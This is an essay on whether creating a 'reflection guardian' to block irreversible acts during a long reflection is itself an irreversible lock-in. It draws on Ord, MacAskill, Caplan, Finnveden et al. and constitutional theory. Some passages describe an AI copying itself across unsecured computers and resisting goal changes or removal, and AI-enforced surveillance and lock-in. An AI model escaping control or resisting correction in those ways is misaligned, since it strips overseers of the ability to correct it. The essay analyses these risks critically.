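# Whether creating an authority to block irreversible acts is itself an irreversible act

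## What a reflection guardian is and why it has been proposed

A reflection guardian is a hypothetical authority whose only power is to block irreversible acts, by anyone, while humanity works out what it values and what future it wants. The idea belongs to political philosophy and to longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter a great deal morally. It grew out of a proposal called the long reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord brought to a wider public between 2018 and 2020. They described a long period of thinking before acting, but said much less about who would enforce the wait.

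### Safety first, then thought

Ord sets out the proposal in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. They include the risks of extinction, of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and of permanent tyranny. In his strategy, humanity first reduces existential risk and keeps it low, then reflects on which future would be best, and only then acts on the answer, for instance by settling other star systems.

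Ord calls the safe condition existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* reproduces his arithmetic showing that staying low is the harder part. If the risk of catastrophe fell to 1% per century and remained there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth every century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks of all future centuries would add up to no more than 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%. A constant risk can also work if it is tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

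Either way, existential security takes more than a quiet century or two. It depends on norms and institutions that keep working for as long as there is anyone to protect, so something close to permanence enters the plan at its first step. (Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have both objected, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, that nobody could get risk so low without taking the very decisions that the reflection was supposed to come before.)

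MacAskill argues for reflection even after the danger has passed because of the record of moral error. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still thought slavery justified, because he believed some people needed it to live good lives. If so able a thinker could be that wrong, people today are probably making mistakes of similar size, and a civilisation that spreads to the stars would take those mistakes with it. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years what is actually of value. Meanwhile they would commit themselves only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as a better understanding of the world or a greater ability to empathise. He thinks it would be reckless to take the short cut of telling obedient and very capable AI systems to find out what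 is right and then do it. He would have such systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, or at most hand over the judgement very gradually.

Ord's version is more relaxed. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that many people might have other projects to pursue, and that the reflection would be a public conversation they could join if they wished. Its questions would include how to govern a growing number of planets and how far people should alter their own bodies. People would not all have to wait for the conversation to finish, since in *The Precipice* Ord asks only for sufficient confidence in the broad shape of the aim before each bold and potentially irreversible step. During a long reflection people can still pass laws, cure diseases and build cities, but they have to refrain from acts that may turn out to be mistakes and that nobody could then correct.

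Estimates of how long the reflection would take differ by a factor of thousands. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)" and said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that it could be as long as it needs to be. Hilary Greaves and her colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford suggested "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in their 2019 research agenda. The same year, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophy and AI, put it at thousands or millions of years. MacAskill gave ten thousand years in one 2018 interview and "a million years or something" in another a few months later.

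MacAskill defends such figures by proportion. A person should spend some time thinking before choosing a career, and a civilisation with a vast future should do the same on its own scale. The Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion years. Ten thousand years is one part in a hundred thousand of that, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years is equivalent to about a month. Although the delay may seem small and even prudent on this scale, whoever enforces the reflection has to hold power for the whole of it, and a million years is two hundred times as long as recorded history. In a text reposted as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, Ord has pointed to national constitutions as proof that people can build constraints that last for hundreds of years. That precedent covers only the shortest of the proposed lengths.

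### Why waiting needs an enforcer

Ord acknowledges that his strategy describes what humanity would do if it were a single agent acting with itself in mind, which he calls the perspective of humanity. He grants that in practice there would be fights. Restraint by nearly everybody isn't enough, because some acts decide the outcome for people who had no part in them.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Each copy flies to another star system and does the same, so one launch by one group could in time claim a large part of the galaxy. A probe that travels close to the speed of light, with a decent head start, stays ahead of anything sent after it. Because the universe is expanding, some distant regions also pass out of reach for good while others are still deliberating. Those who do catch up may find that the first arrivals have had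 a whole star's energy to prepare a defence.

Or suppose someone deploys, by choice or by accident, an AI system that is more capable than people and can defeat every attempt to change its goals or take away its power. This would end the reflection, and whatever everyone else had concluded about the good life by then would no longer make much difference.

There is also a selection effect, which Ord described to 80,000 Hours with AI in mind. Some people put the chance of disaster from a risky step at 50%, some at 20% and some at 2%, and those with the lowest estimates will tend to be the ones who go ahead. The world as a whole therefore ends up about as careful as the least careful party able to act.

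This problem gets much worse over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred groups can launch self-replicating probes, and that each independently has a one in ten thousand chance of doing so in any given century, which is an optimistic assumption. The chance that nobody launches is about 95% over five centuries, about 37% over ten thousand years, and practically zero over a million years. Given enough goodwill, voluntary restraint might just protect a reflection of the length Ord has in mind, but it could not protect one lasting MacAskill's million years unless the temptation to launch disappeared.

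People might be tempted to defect for respectable reasons as well as selfish ones. Some would defect for land and resources. Others would be certain that further thought could not change their minds, or would see the debate turning against them and leave while they could. Someone who believes that each century of delay loses an enormous amount of good has a moral reason to act before the reflection ends. When MacAskill discussed sharing out the universe equally among everyone now alive, he left open whether anyone could enforce the bargain, and said that the design of the long reflection needed far more work.

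### An authority that can only say no

The reflection guardian is the enforcer proposed on the basis of this reasoning. Its only power is to stop acts that nobody could later undo. It does not run schools or redistribute wealth, and it cannot order anyone to settle a planet or adopt a constitution. But it must be able to stop anyone, including great powers, coalitions of great powers and its own founders.

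World government in the ordinary sense is much broader. It is a common political authority over all humankind, with full responsibility for lawmaking and administration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces the ideal to ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought, and the wish to prevent another war of global devastation gave it new force in the twentieth century. The ideal also appeals to people who worry about existential risk. According to the essay *Singleton*, under a single world government the risk of nuclear war would fade, one strategy against pandemics would replace many, and workable rules for synthetic biology or AI would at least become conceivable. But the essay makes a large exception for a stable global tyranny protected by mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk.

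Ord shares that worry. He described to Fitch "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and people may never escape it, and he warned against assuming that humanity does best when it is as unified as possible. In *The Precipice* he prefers a bare minimum of binding international constraints, enough to keep a few actors from endangering everyone's future, to a world with a single point of control. He would rather not make even those constraints absolute and points to constitutions as a model, since most allow amendment but set a very high bar for it.

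The guardian looks like Ord's minimum in scope, but its strength may make it the single point of control that he wants to avoid. It can't be modest in strength, because a constraint binds a great power only if something can enforce it. Ord expects that nations will not lightly give up the sovereignty that even a limited institution would need from them, though he thinks a global crisis could change their minds quickly, as the Second World War did before the founding of the United Nations. He leaves fairly open how much force would back his constraints, whereas the guardian would have whatever force turns out to be necessary.

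A guardian could acquire its force without a treaty. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether an organisation that develops artificial general intelligence (AI able to do practically any intellectual work that people can do) might become a world government in practice without anyone having voted for one. That could happen if AI progress were very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, which Forethought does not rule out. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. A government-led project faces no such check at home. The guardian might therefore be an international agency with inspectors and weapons, an AI system, or a state that developed artificial general intelligence first and promised to use its lead only to block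 irreversible acts.

### What "irreversible" covers

For the guardian's purposes, an act is irreversible if people cannot undo its effects with any resources they could realistically commit. The obstacles vary from case to case.

Some acts are physically impossible to reverse. Nobody can call back a radio message already on its way to another star, because nothing travels faster than the message. Other acts could physically be reversed, but not in practice. Ord imagines an AI system that copies itself onto millions of unsecured computers across the internet and builds up resources from there. A technician could quickly delete any one copy, but no one could find them all. Political irreversibility is stranger, because people may already have the means to reverse the situation. Ord's example is a society in which a small number of people live well by oppressing the rest, and use advanced surveillance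 and reliable lie detection to keep it that way. Ending the arrangement would take coordinated disobedience, which the arrangement makes impossible to organise.

That last example is also a case of lock-in, a state in which some values, rulers or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing left in the world can change them. Lock-in is closely related to irreversible acts, but an irreversible act need not cause it. The radio message cannot be recalled, yet it may well change nothing. A civilisation can also waste its future without any irreversible act. Ord mentions people who continue along a bad path for millions of years although they could have turned back at any time. He counts this as a failure to achieve humanity's potential, not as an existential catastrophe. A guardian would not help them, because there would never be an act for it to block.

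To do its work, the guardian has to withstand everyone who wants to remove it, and over thousands of years some of those people will have excellent reasons. An authority that strong may be politically irreversible from the day it takes power. If it never gives up that power, its founders will have caused a lock-in themselves, before the reflection that was supposed to inform such choices has properly begun. The question is whether anyone can create the guardian without doing what it exists to prevent. There are three designs to test: founding it in stages that each need renewal, giving someone else the power to revoke it, and fixing in advance the date or condition on which it dissolves.

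## How a guardian becomes impossible to remove

In his novel *1984*, George Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group grow up, or its members lose the confidence and will to govern. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the list in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Because the list concerns how power ends, however rulers use it, it applies to a benign reflection guardian as much as to a tyranny. A guardian's strength protects it from revolt and from discontented middle groups, and if it has no rivals, no outsider can conquer it. It could still lose the will to govern, but changed attitudes and advanced technology might prevent that too.

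### Strength

The simplest reason a guardian might be permanent comes from its job description:

1. The guardian can stop any coalition from carrying out an act that it has decided to block.
2. To remove the guardian against its will, some coalition would have to carry out an act.
3. So the guardian can stop anyone from removing it against its will.
4. The guardian will always decide to block its own removal.
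5. So nobody will ever remove it.

Premise 1 seems to go beyond the definition, which gives the guardian only enough strength to block irreversible acts, but blocking those acts against a patient opponent also requires surviving attempts to remove it. Suppose the guardian's strength is specialised, so that it controls every launch site and every large computing centre but depends on national governments for food, pay and recruits. It could stop a self-replicating probe, yet it would not survive a strike by its suppliers. A coalition set on launching a probe would therefore start with the strike, wait for the guardian to collapse and launch afterwards.

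Letting only a very large coalition remove the guardian runs into the same difficulty. If nine tenths of the world's powers acting together could overcome it, they could also carry out any irreversible act it was meant to block. Founders might reasonably accept that, but the guardian could no longer stop every group.

Premise 4 is much weaker because it is a claim about what the guardian wants, which the definition doesn't specify. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let the population change the system by voting. They think it might even be good for some institutions to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A guardian built this way would step down if it were voted out, even though nobody could force it to.

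Ord's definition of lock-in in *The Precipice* depends on whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on whose abilities count. For example, the guardian can end its own rule, but nobody else can. They instead define a feature of the future as locked in when there was real uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run and there is now much less. By that standard, a guardian that could stay for ever but will predictably leave has not locked in its own rule.

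Even a guardian with no love of power would have a reason to resist removal. The people trying to remove it will often include some who plan an irreversible act, and it may be unable to tell who they are. A conscientious guardian would refuse to go whenever it was unsure. (Its own rule might also require it to veto its abolition, which is a separate problem.) The strength argument therefore proves only that the guardian can't be removed without its consent, which is a narrower claim than the argument's conclusion. The permanence risk is then the chance that the guardian refuses when it should agree, which depends on who runs it and on how long their successors go on thinking as the founders did.

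### No rivals

Caplan tries to explain why some rulers gave up power when they could have kept it. He studies totalitarian regimes, which seek to control nearly every area of life. The main ones were short-lived, and he asks whether that was inherent in the system or just luck.

Of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, only Nazi Germany fell to conquest. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have remained dictator for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors changed the regimes. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping played down Maoist ideology and in practice privatised farming. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader, and his moderate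 reforms snowballed until the state broke up in 1991.

Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so the systems' failures don't explain why they ended. Caplan thinks the new leaders could have kept the old system going but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. If he is right, these cases are evidence against premise 4, because they show leaders of a very strong institution choosing not to use all of its strength.

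He thinks they lost heart mainly because freer countries existed next door. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and so protect its future leaders from such comparisons. But then it could no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and it would fall behind until foreigners could overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

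A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to look at, and the state would have no competitor to fall behind. It could even gain by stagnating, since the rule "Avoid all change" is easier to follow correctly than a rule against only changes that threaten the regime.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a reflection guardian. A guardian leaves national governments in place, so its officials could still compare one country with another, but not a world under a guardian with a world without one. If blocking the settlement of other stars for ten thousand years turned out to be a mistake, there would be no neighbouring civilisation whose success made it obvious.

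The historical evidence is also limited. Caplan concedes that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one data point. He adds that ordinary authoritarian regimes have been quite durable even with freer neighbours, because many give their people reasonably good lives and comparison with other countries is only mildly demoralising. A mild guardian might therefore last a long time with or without rivals, and the absence of rivals matters most if the guardian turns bad.

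Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
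| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan says that these figures are guesses, and no model or data set supports them. He defends the exercise by arguing that explicit probabilities clarify a debate and force people to revise their views consistently. The most informative comparison in the table is between the second and third rows. He thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world that keeps its present number of countries. If nearly all of his 5% comes from futures with one world state, he implicitly gives such a state about a one in five chance of arising.

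The 25% figure is for a full world government, so it isn't an estimate of the risk that the guardian becomes permanent. It is probably too high in one respect, because a world government has far more ways to oppress people than an authority that can only block actions. But it also leaves out the possibility of a humane guardian that stays ten thousand years too long, which would count as a failure here without being totalitarian.

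Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of decaying later, when no outside world would be left as a safety valve. In a post for Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could help bring about the greater threat of totalitarianism. The guardian's supporters are in roughly the same position, although they want a much narrower authority.

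### Changed attitudes

In Caplan's account, new leaders softened totalitarian rule largely because officials at the top had lost faith in it. Under a guardian, faith in the system could instead grow. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that people who grew up in a static world of discussion about values would get used to it, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the arrangement might well continue for ever.

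The argument depends on the world really being static. Hanson thinks it would be, because the irreversible change that would have to be prevented is quite common. He says that many small, correlated local choices add up within a few decades to changes so broad and deep that people could undo them only with enormous effort. Preventing such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

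In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib calculate that growth of 3% a year would make the economy roughly 360 times larger in two hundred years. A two-century reflection meant to prepare for such a transformation would first have to stop it, which would mean blocking even modest growth. They worry that such a policy would be illiberal in practice, even if it sounds liberal in the abstract.

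A guardian can avoid creating Hanson's static world by reading its mandate narrowly. It would then block the launch of a probe or the release of an uncontrollable AI system, but let the economy, public opinion and the way people live change freely. Hanson's claim about attitudes would then be much weaker. But large irreversible changes would still happen during the reflection, because no single act would cause them and the guardian would have nothing to block. The guardian would also have to keep its forces ahead of an economy hundreds of times larger than the one in which it began.

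People may well adapt to a static world. Most human societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly by modern standards, and the people in them seldom treated this as an emergency. People could also become bored or resentful. But a consensus rule makes the guardian easier to keep than to remove. If removal takes 90% of the vote, its supporters need only a little more than 10% to block it.

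An example with invented numbers shows why the direction of the drift matters so much. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that a consensus forms to end the guardian. If the chance stays at 1%, the guardian has about a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years and is almost certain to end eventually. But suppose people grow fonder of the arrangement and the chance halves every century, to 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on. The chances for all future centuries then add up to only 2%, so the guardian has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Ord's hope for existential security rests on the same arithmetic, applied to the chance of a catastrophe rather than the chance of ending the guardian.

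People who sincerely prefer the static world could fairly claim the right to keep it if they had reached that preference by reflection. Hanson worries that the arrangement itself would produce the preference, in which case habit would have settled the reflection's most important question.

### Technology

People eventually die, and their successors may think differently. Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, because the real danger to it comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He was more afraid of technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose the sceptics or medicine that stops leaders from ageing. He thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. But Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders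 Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would last only about four years longer without ageing.

Longer lives may therefore matter less than Caplan supposed. *AGI and Lock-in* is about an institution whose essential work no longer depends on people. Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and costs no more than human labour. They claim that, with such AI, an institution could feasibly pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

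The first step is to record the guardian's goal in enough detail. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought, and later readers cannot ask them about cases they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time learning from the founders how to interpret the rule in difficult cases. It could keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would destroy them all.

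The second step is error correction. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. The chance keeps falling exponentially as copies are added, and better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. The method works for digital data and requires errors to be independent. A meteor that destroys a whole computer would destroy every copy on it at once, so the copies have to be far apart.

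Perfect storage does not guarantee perfect loyalty, because an AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change what it values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up fresh copies of the original system, gives them the evidence in different orders and compares their verdicts.
- It often resets working systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
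- Less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones, and inspect their internal workings for signs of changed goals.

If all this failed, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid the lines of thought that cause the trouble and, in the extreme case, halt progress in philosophy. A reflection guardian would defeat its own purpose if it did that to the public. It might try to shield only its own systems from unsettling arguments, but then it could not follow the debate whose outcome is supposed to determine when it should leave.

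In the last step, the guardian becomes what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. A strike cannot bring it down because loyal AI systems do all its essential work. If necessary, it could prevent active resistance by assigning an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour at 2022 prices, and they expected the cost to fall a great deal.

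That much surveillance would probably be unnecessary. They think the institution might need to robustly prevent only two things: the building of extremely destructive weapons or rival forces, and unauthorised departures into space. A reflection guardian would have to prevent almost exactly the same things to do its ordinary work. Founders therefore could not equip it for that work without also giving it most of what it would need to make itself permanent.

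Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving information and defending against disruption, but less sure that goals would remain stable. Their argument also assumes that someone solves the alignment problem, that is, how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think solving a fairly easy version would be enough, because the systems need only be about as capable as humans and need not compete with less safe ones, which a dominant institution could ban. Goldstein and Salib object to a related assumption, arguing that AI agents may have goals of their own, which could bring them into the same conflicts with rulers that human supporters have always had.

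Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) adds that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" even though nobody has to let it die. These examples are evidence against the idea that AI institutions would become stable without anyone trying. They are weaker evidence against the stability of an institution that works to stay stable, because it could restart its founders from a saved copy and ask them what they meant, which a city cannot do. Hanson also thinks that central powers strong enough to promote a long reflection could themselves cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears, so his view of the danger of founding a guardian is close to that of the lock-in theorists.

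An institution could become locked in without having all these safeguards on its first day, if it improved its own stability faster than the dangers to it accumulated.

### Whether a dominant institution could arise

In their reply, Goldstein and Salib mainly challenge the assumption of dominance. They point out that no entity in history has been a dominant institution as *AGI and Lock-in* defines one. They therefore see whether and how such an institution could emerge as the most important question about lock-in, and one that is more political than technological. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to prevent that sort of dominance. If AGI arrives in liberal democracies, they see no obvious way for a single power that nobody can challenge to emerge.

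Finnveden and colleagues describe a possible path in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and arm it. Groups with different values could strike a bargain and build AI systems to enforce it, each knowing that the others could not back out later. Goldstein and Salib are unconvinced, because people in liberal societies already have contracts, legislation and elections, which bind them with varying strength and for varying lengths of time. It isn't clear to them why people would want a bargain so strong and long-lasting.

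This is a serious reply to a forecast. Leaving other routes aside, the probability of lock-in is the probability that a dominant institution comes into being, multiplied by the probability of lock-in if it does. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about the second factor. If the first is very small, lock-in is unlikely, however durable the institution would be once it existed.

Someone who proposes a reflection guardian, by contrast, intends to bring about D, or something close to it. If the founders succeed, the first factor equals one, and only the second still matters. At that point, the fact that no such institution has ever existed is not reassuring, because it means that nobody has any experience of removing one.

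The guardian does not have to meet every part of the definition. Its founders could try to create it without the determination to keep power for as long as possible, and it might not need complete economic superiority. But it does need military superiority over any possible coalition, and any guardian that takes its task seriously has a reason to resist removal while the task seems unfinished.

Goldstein and Salib's argument does count against the proposal in another way, because it gives reason to doubt that anyone could carry it out by consent. Governments that value their ability to change course would hesitate to arm an authority they could never disarm, and their hesitation would be sensible because the second factor might be high. A state that had developed AGI well ahead of the others might not need their consent. It could found the guardian alone, leaving the rest of the world no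 chance to attach conditions.

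## Whether the guardian's own rule forbids creating or abolishing it

A reflection guardian enforces one rule: nobody may carry out an irreversible act until it has been approved through reflection. MacAskill takes a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks humanity should spend many centuries working things out "before taking irreversible actions like locking in values or spreading across the stars" (quoted in Hanson, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). Giving power to an authority that nobody can remove also seems irreversible. If it is, the rule forbids its supporters from creating the authority that would enforce it.

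### The founding

The argument against the founding is short:

1. Nobody may carry out an irreversible act until reflection has approved it.
2. Founding a guardian that nobody can remove is an irreversible act.
3. When the founders act, reflection has not yet approved anything.
4. So nobody may found the guardian.

Supporters could deny that founding the guardian is irreversible. Nobody can remove a strong guardian without its consent, but it may consent one day, so the founders only risk making it permanent. The rule then needs a limit on acceptable risk. If the founders may take a 10% chance that the guardian never leaves, an AI company will ask why it may not release a system with a 10% chance of escaping human control for good. The founders could answer that their risk is worth taking and the company's isn't. They may well be right, but the rule as stated has no provision for weighing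 benefits against risks, so they would be relying on some other principle.

Or humanity could reflect before founding the guardian, perhaps by debating a draft charter for twenty years. But somebody could launch a probe during that debate, and a debate short enough to be safe might not settle much.

The objection goes back at least to August 2020, when Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raised it against the whole plan of achieving security first and reflecting afterwards. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, he argues, would take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to consider. He says the same of human enhancement. MacAskill hopes that intellectually augmented people would converge on the right moral view,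 but whether people should augment themselves is one of the main questions for the reflection.

Stocker argues that the more likely some group is to break the reflection, the less others gain by waiting, and the more tempted they are to break it too. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could enforce the reflection. Humanity would therefore have to choose a political system before reflecting on which one it wants.

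Stocker considers one way out, that the reflection might be very short. He takes an estimate from the literature on simulated worlds that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy were mainly a matter of computation, the reflection might take days and need no guardian. He replies that people would first have to build the machine, and could ruin their future in the meantime.

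His argument is stronger about enforcement than about security in general. He gives little reason to think that every route to security is irreversible, and he accepts that people may be able to repair environmental damage. For example, governments could cut their nuclear arsenals under a treaty with inspections and later withdraw from it. But a guardian would be useless if anyone could withdraw from it, so allowing withdrawal doesn't answer the objection to creating one. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection reports the more general conclusion that, if reducing existential risk always involves giving up some options, it makes little sense to treat security and reflection as stages to be completed one after the other.

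### The exit

Although abolishing the guardian looks easier to reverse than founding it, abolition makes every blocked act possible again at once, and restoring the guardian doesn't undo what was done in the meantime. If people disband the agency on Monday and vote to restore it on Friday, the restored agency can't call back a self-replicating probe that someone launched on Wednesday.

A guardian that blocked only acts that are irreversible in themselves would be easy to get round. It also has to block acts that make irreversible ones possible, and abolishing the guardian would make more of them possible than any other act.

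The rule allows irreversible acts that reflection has approved, so it doesn't make the guardian permanent by definition. But suppose that after ten thousand years people have examined a thousand kinds of irreversible act, approved 990 and rejected ten. The guardian can permit the 990, but if it disbands, nobody will be there to stop the other ten. It has to stay or hand over to a successor strong enough to stop them, which would be another guardian. There will also be acts that nobody has thought of yet. On this reading, the guardian can leave only once reflection has approved every irreversible act that anyone might commit in its absence, which may never happen.

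A more generous reading of the rule lets people approve the abolition as a single act, including its dangers. The guardian could then leave without breaking its own rule. But someone has to certify that people reached this verdict through reflection and that the debate wasn't rigged or cut short. If the guardian certifies this, abolishing it still requires its consent.

The rule also restricts only acts, and carrying on as before hardly counts as an act. Staying in place therefore seems to lose nothing, even though distant galaxies pass out of reach every century. A guardian that reads the rule literally will stay whenever it is in doubt. The rule thus protects whatever arrangement already exists, because it forbids both creating a guardian and abolishing an existing one.

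### A contradiction or a cost

MacAskill calls a related difficulty the lock-in paradox. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him as saying that people need to "lock-in some institutions and ideas" to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values". A Happier World, a video series based on his book, applies the point to reason, reflection, empathy and openness to other views, and calls it "a paradox we're happy to live with".

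The guardian's rule is self-defeating, because people who follow it strictly can never found the guardian that would enforce it. "Paradox" is slightly too strong a word, though. A rule contradicts itself if nobody could obey it, and people can obey this one by never founding a guardian. It is like a notice on a wall that reads "No notices on this wall". Whoever put it up broke the rule, but passers-by can understand it and comply.

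MacAskill's own version isn't self-defeating, because he accepts a smaller lock-in to avoid a larger one. The difficulty is therefore a drawback if the aim is to minimize lock-in, and an obstacle only if the rule is an absolute ban.

The downside may be much greater for a guardian than for the values in the video. People raised to value free speech and open debate can still argue for giving them up, and a later generation could act on that argument. People under a guardian would be free to argue for abolishing it, but they might not be able to abolish it.

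### Ross's puzzle about constitutions

Lawyers and philosophers have worked for decades on the similar problem of whether people can use a constitution's amendment clause to amend the clause itself. Alf Ross, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argued in the journal *Mind* in 1969 that doing so would be contradictory.

*A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) explains that Ross began with the source of legal authority. A minister gets her power from a statute, parliament passed the statute, and parliament gets its power from the constitution. The chain must end at a highest authority and a basic rule that establishes it. In Denmark, Ross's example, the obvious candidate for the basic rule was article 88 of the constitution, which governs amendments. Either the highest authority enacted this rule, and so created itself, or nobody enacted it and people have to take its validity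 as a fact.

The philosopher Peter Suber turned the puzzle into a deduction in his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). The version below follows the one that Suber, in *Self-Application*, gives, with some figures added:

1. Under the old clause, an amendment is valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, which lowers the requirement to two thirds.
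3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if, and only if, two thirds of the states ratify it.

An amendment with 70% support is invalid under step 1 but valid under step 3. The conclusion therefore contradicts one of its premises, which cannot happen in a sound deduction. Ross inferred that the old clause cannot legally produce the new one.

Most people reply that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, shows that this wouldn't satisfy Ross, because the new clause still gets its authority from a clause it contradicts, even if citizens never face two conflicting laws at once. It is also unclear how the old clause can go on giving authority to anything if it is no longer valid.

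Ross also gave the example of a son who must obey his father in everything, and whose father tells him to stop obeying. If the son then does as he likes because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and his father can order him to obey again. Similarly, if a guardian abolished itself by decree, people would be free only because the guardian had said so, and only until it reversed the decree. To give up its authority for good, it would have to dismantle its forces so that it could not enforce a new order.

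Ross's solution was to assume an unwritten rule above article 88. This rule required people to obey the authority set up by article 88 until that authority named a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. People could then change article 88 without contradiction, because the unwritten rule authorized the change, but they could never change the unwritten rule itself.

### Suber's reply

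Suber thinks Ross tried to use logic to settle a question about what people do. When Suber wrote, 47 American states had amended the amendment clauses of their constitutions, many of them more than once. No court had struck down any of these changes, and nobody except Ross seems to have complained of a contradiction.

Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, traces the mistake to the idea that a law is valid only if it follows logically from earlier valid laws. Taken strictly, this would mean that every law needs an infinite series of earlier laws behind it. No law has one, so no law would be valid. He prefers a theory he develops from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which law ultimately gets its authority from the people who live under it and the officials who apply it. If they accept the new clause, it is law, even if it contradicts the old one. Their acceptance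 may come afterwards. Hart wrote that "all that succeeds is success" when courts settle questions about their own powers and get their authority accepted later.

This account of law is convincing, and it applies to the guardian in one respect. Self-reference will not stop anyone from founding or abolishing a guardian, because the result stands if people accept it, even if logicians object.

The reply doesn't show that founding a guardian would be right. Suber notes that Hart's theory explains what makes something law, not what makes it legitimate. People in an American state who dislike their new amendment clause can usually amend it again, so their continued acceptance is some evidence that they approve of it. People under a guardian might accept it only because they have no alternative. If gaining acceptance were enough, a tyrant who gained it would have the same authority as a well-meaning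 guardian.

Da Silva defends a more cautious view, between those of Ross and Suber. He agrees that courts may apply a changed amendment clause and that everyone may live happily under it, but he thinks the change begins a new legal order rather than continuing the old one. In 1985 Brazil's legislature amended an authoritarian constitution to summon an assembly, which wrote the democratic constitution of 1988. Even this counts as "usurpation" in his technical sense, a break in the chain of legal authority, however peaceful or welcome. If he is right, founding a guardian can't be routine business under the existing rules, though careful procedure can make it more acceptable.

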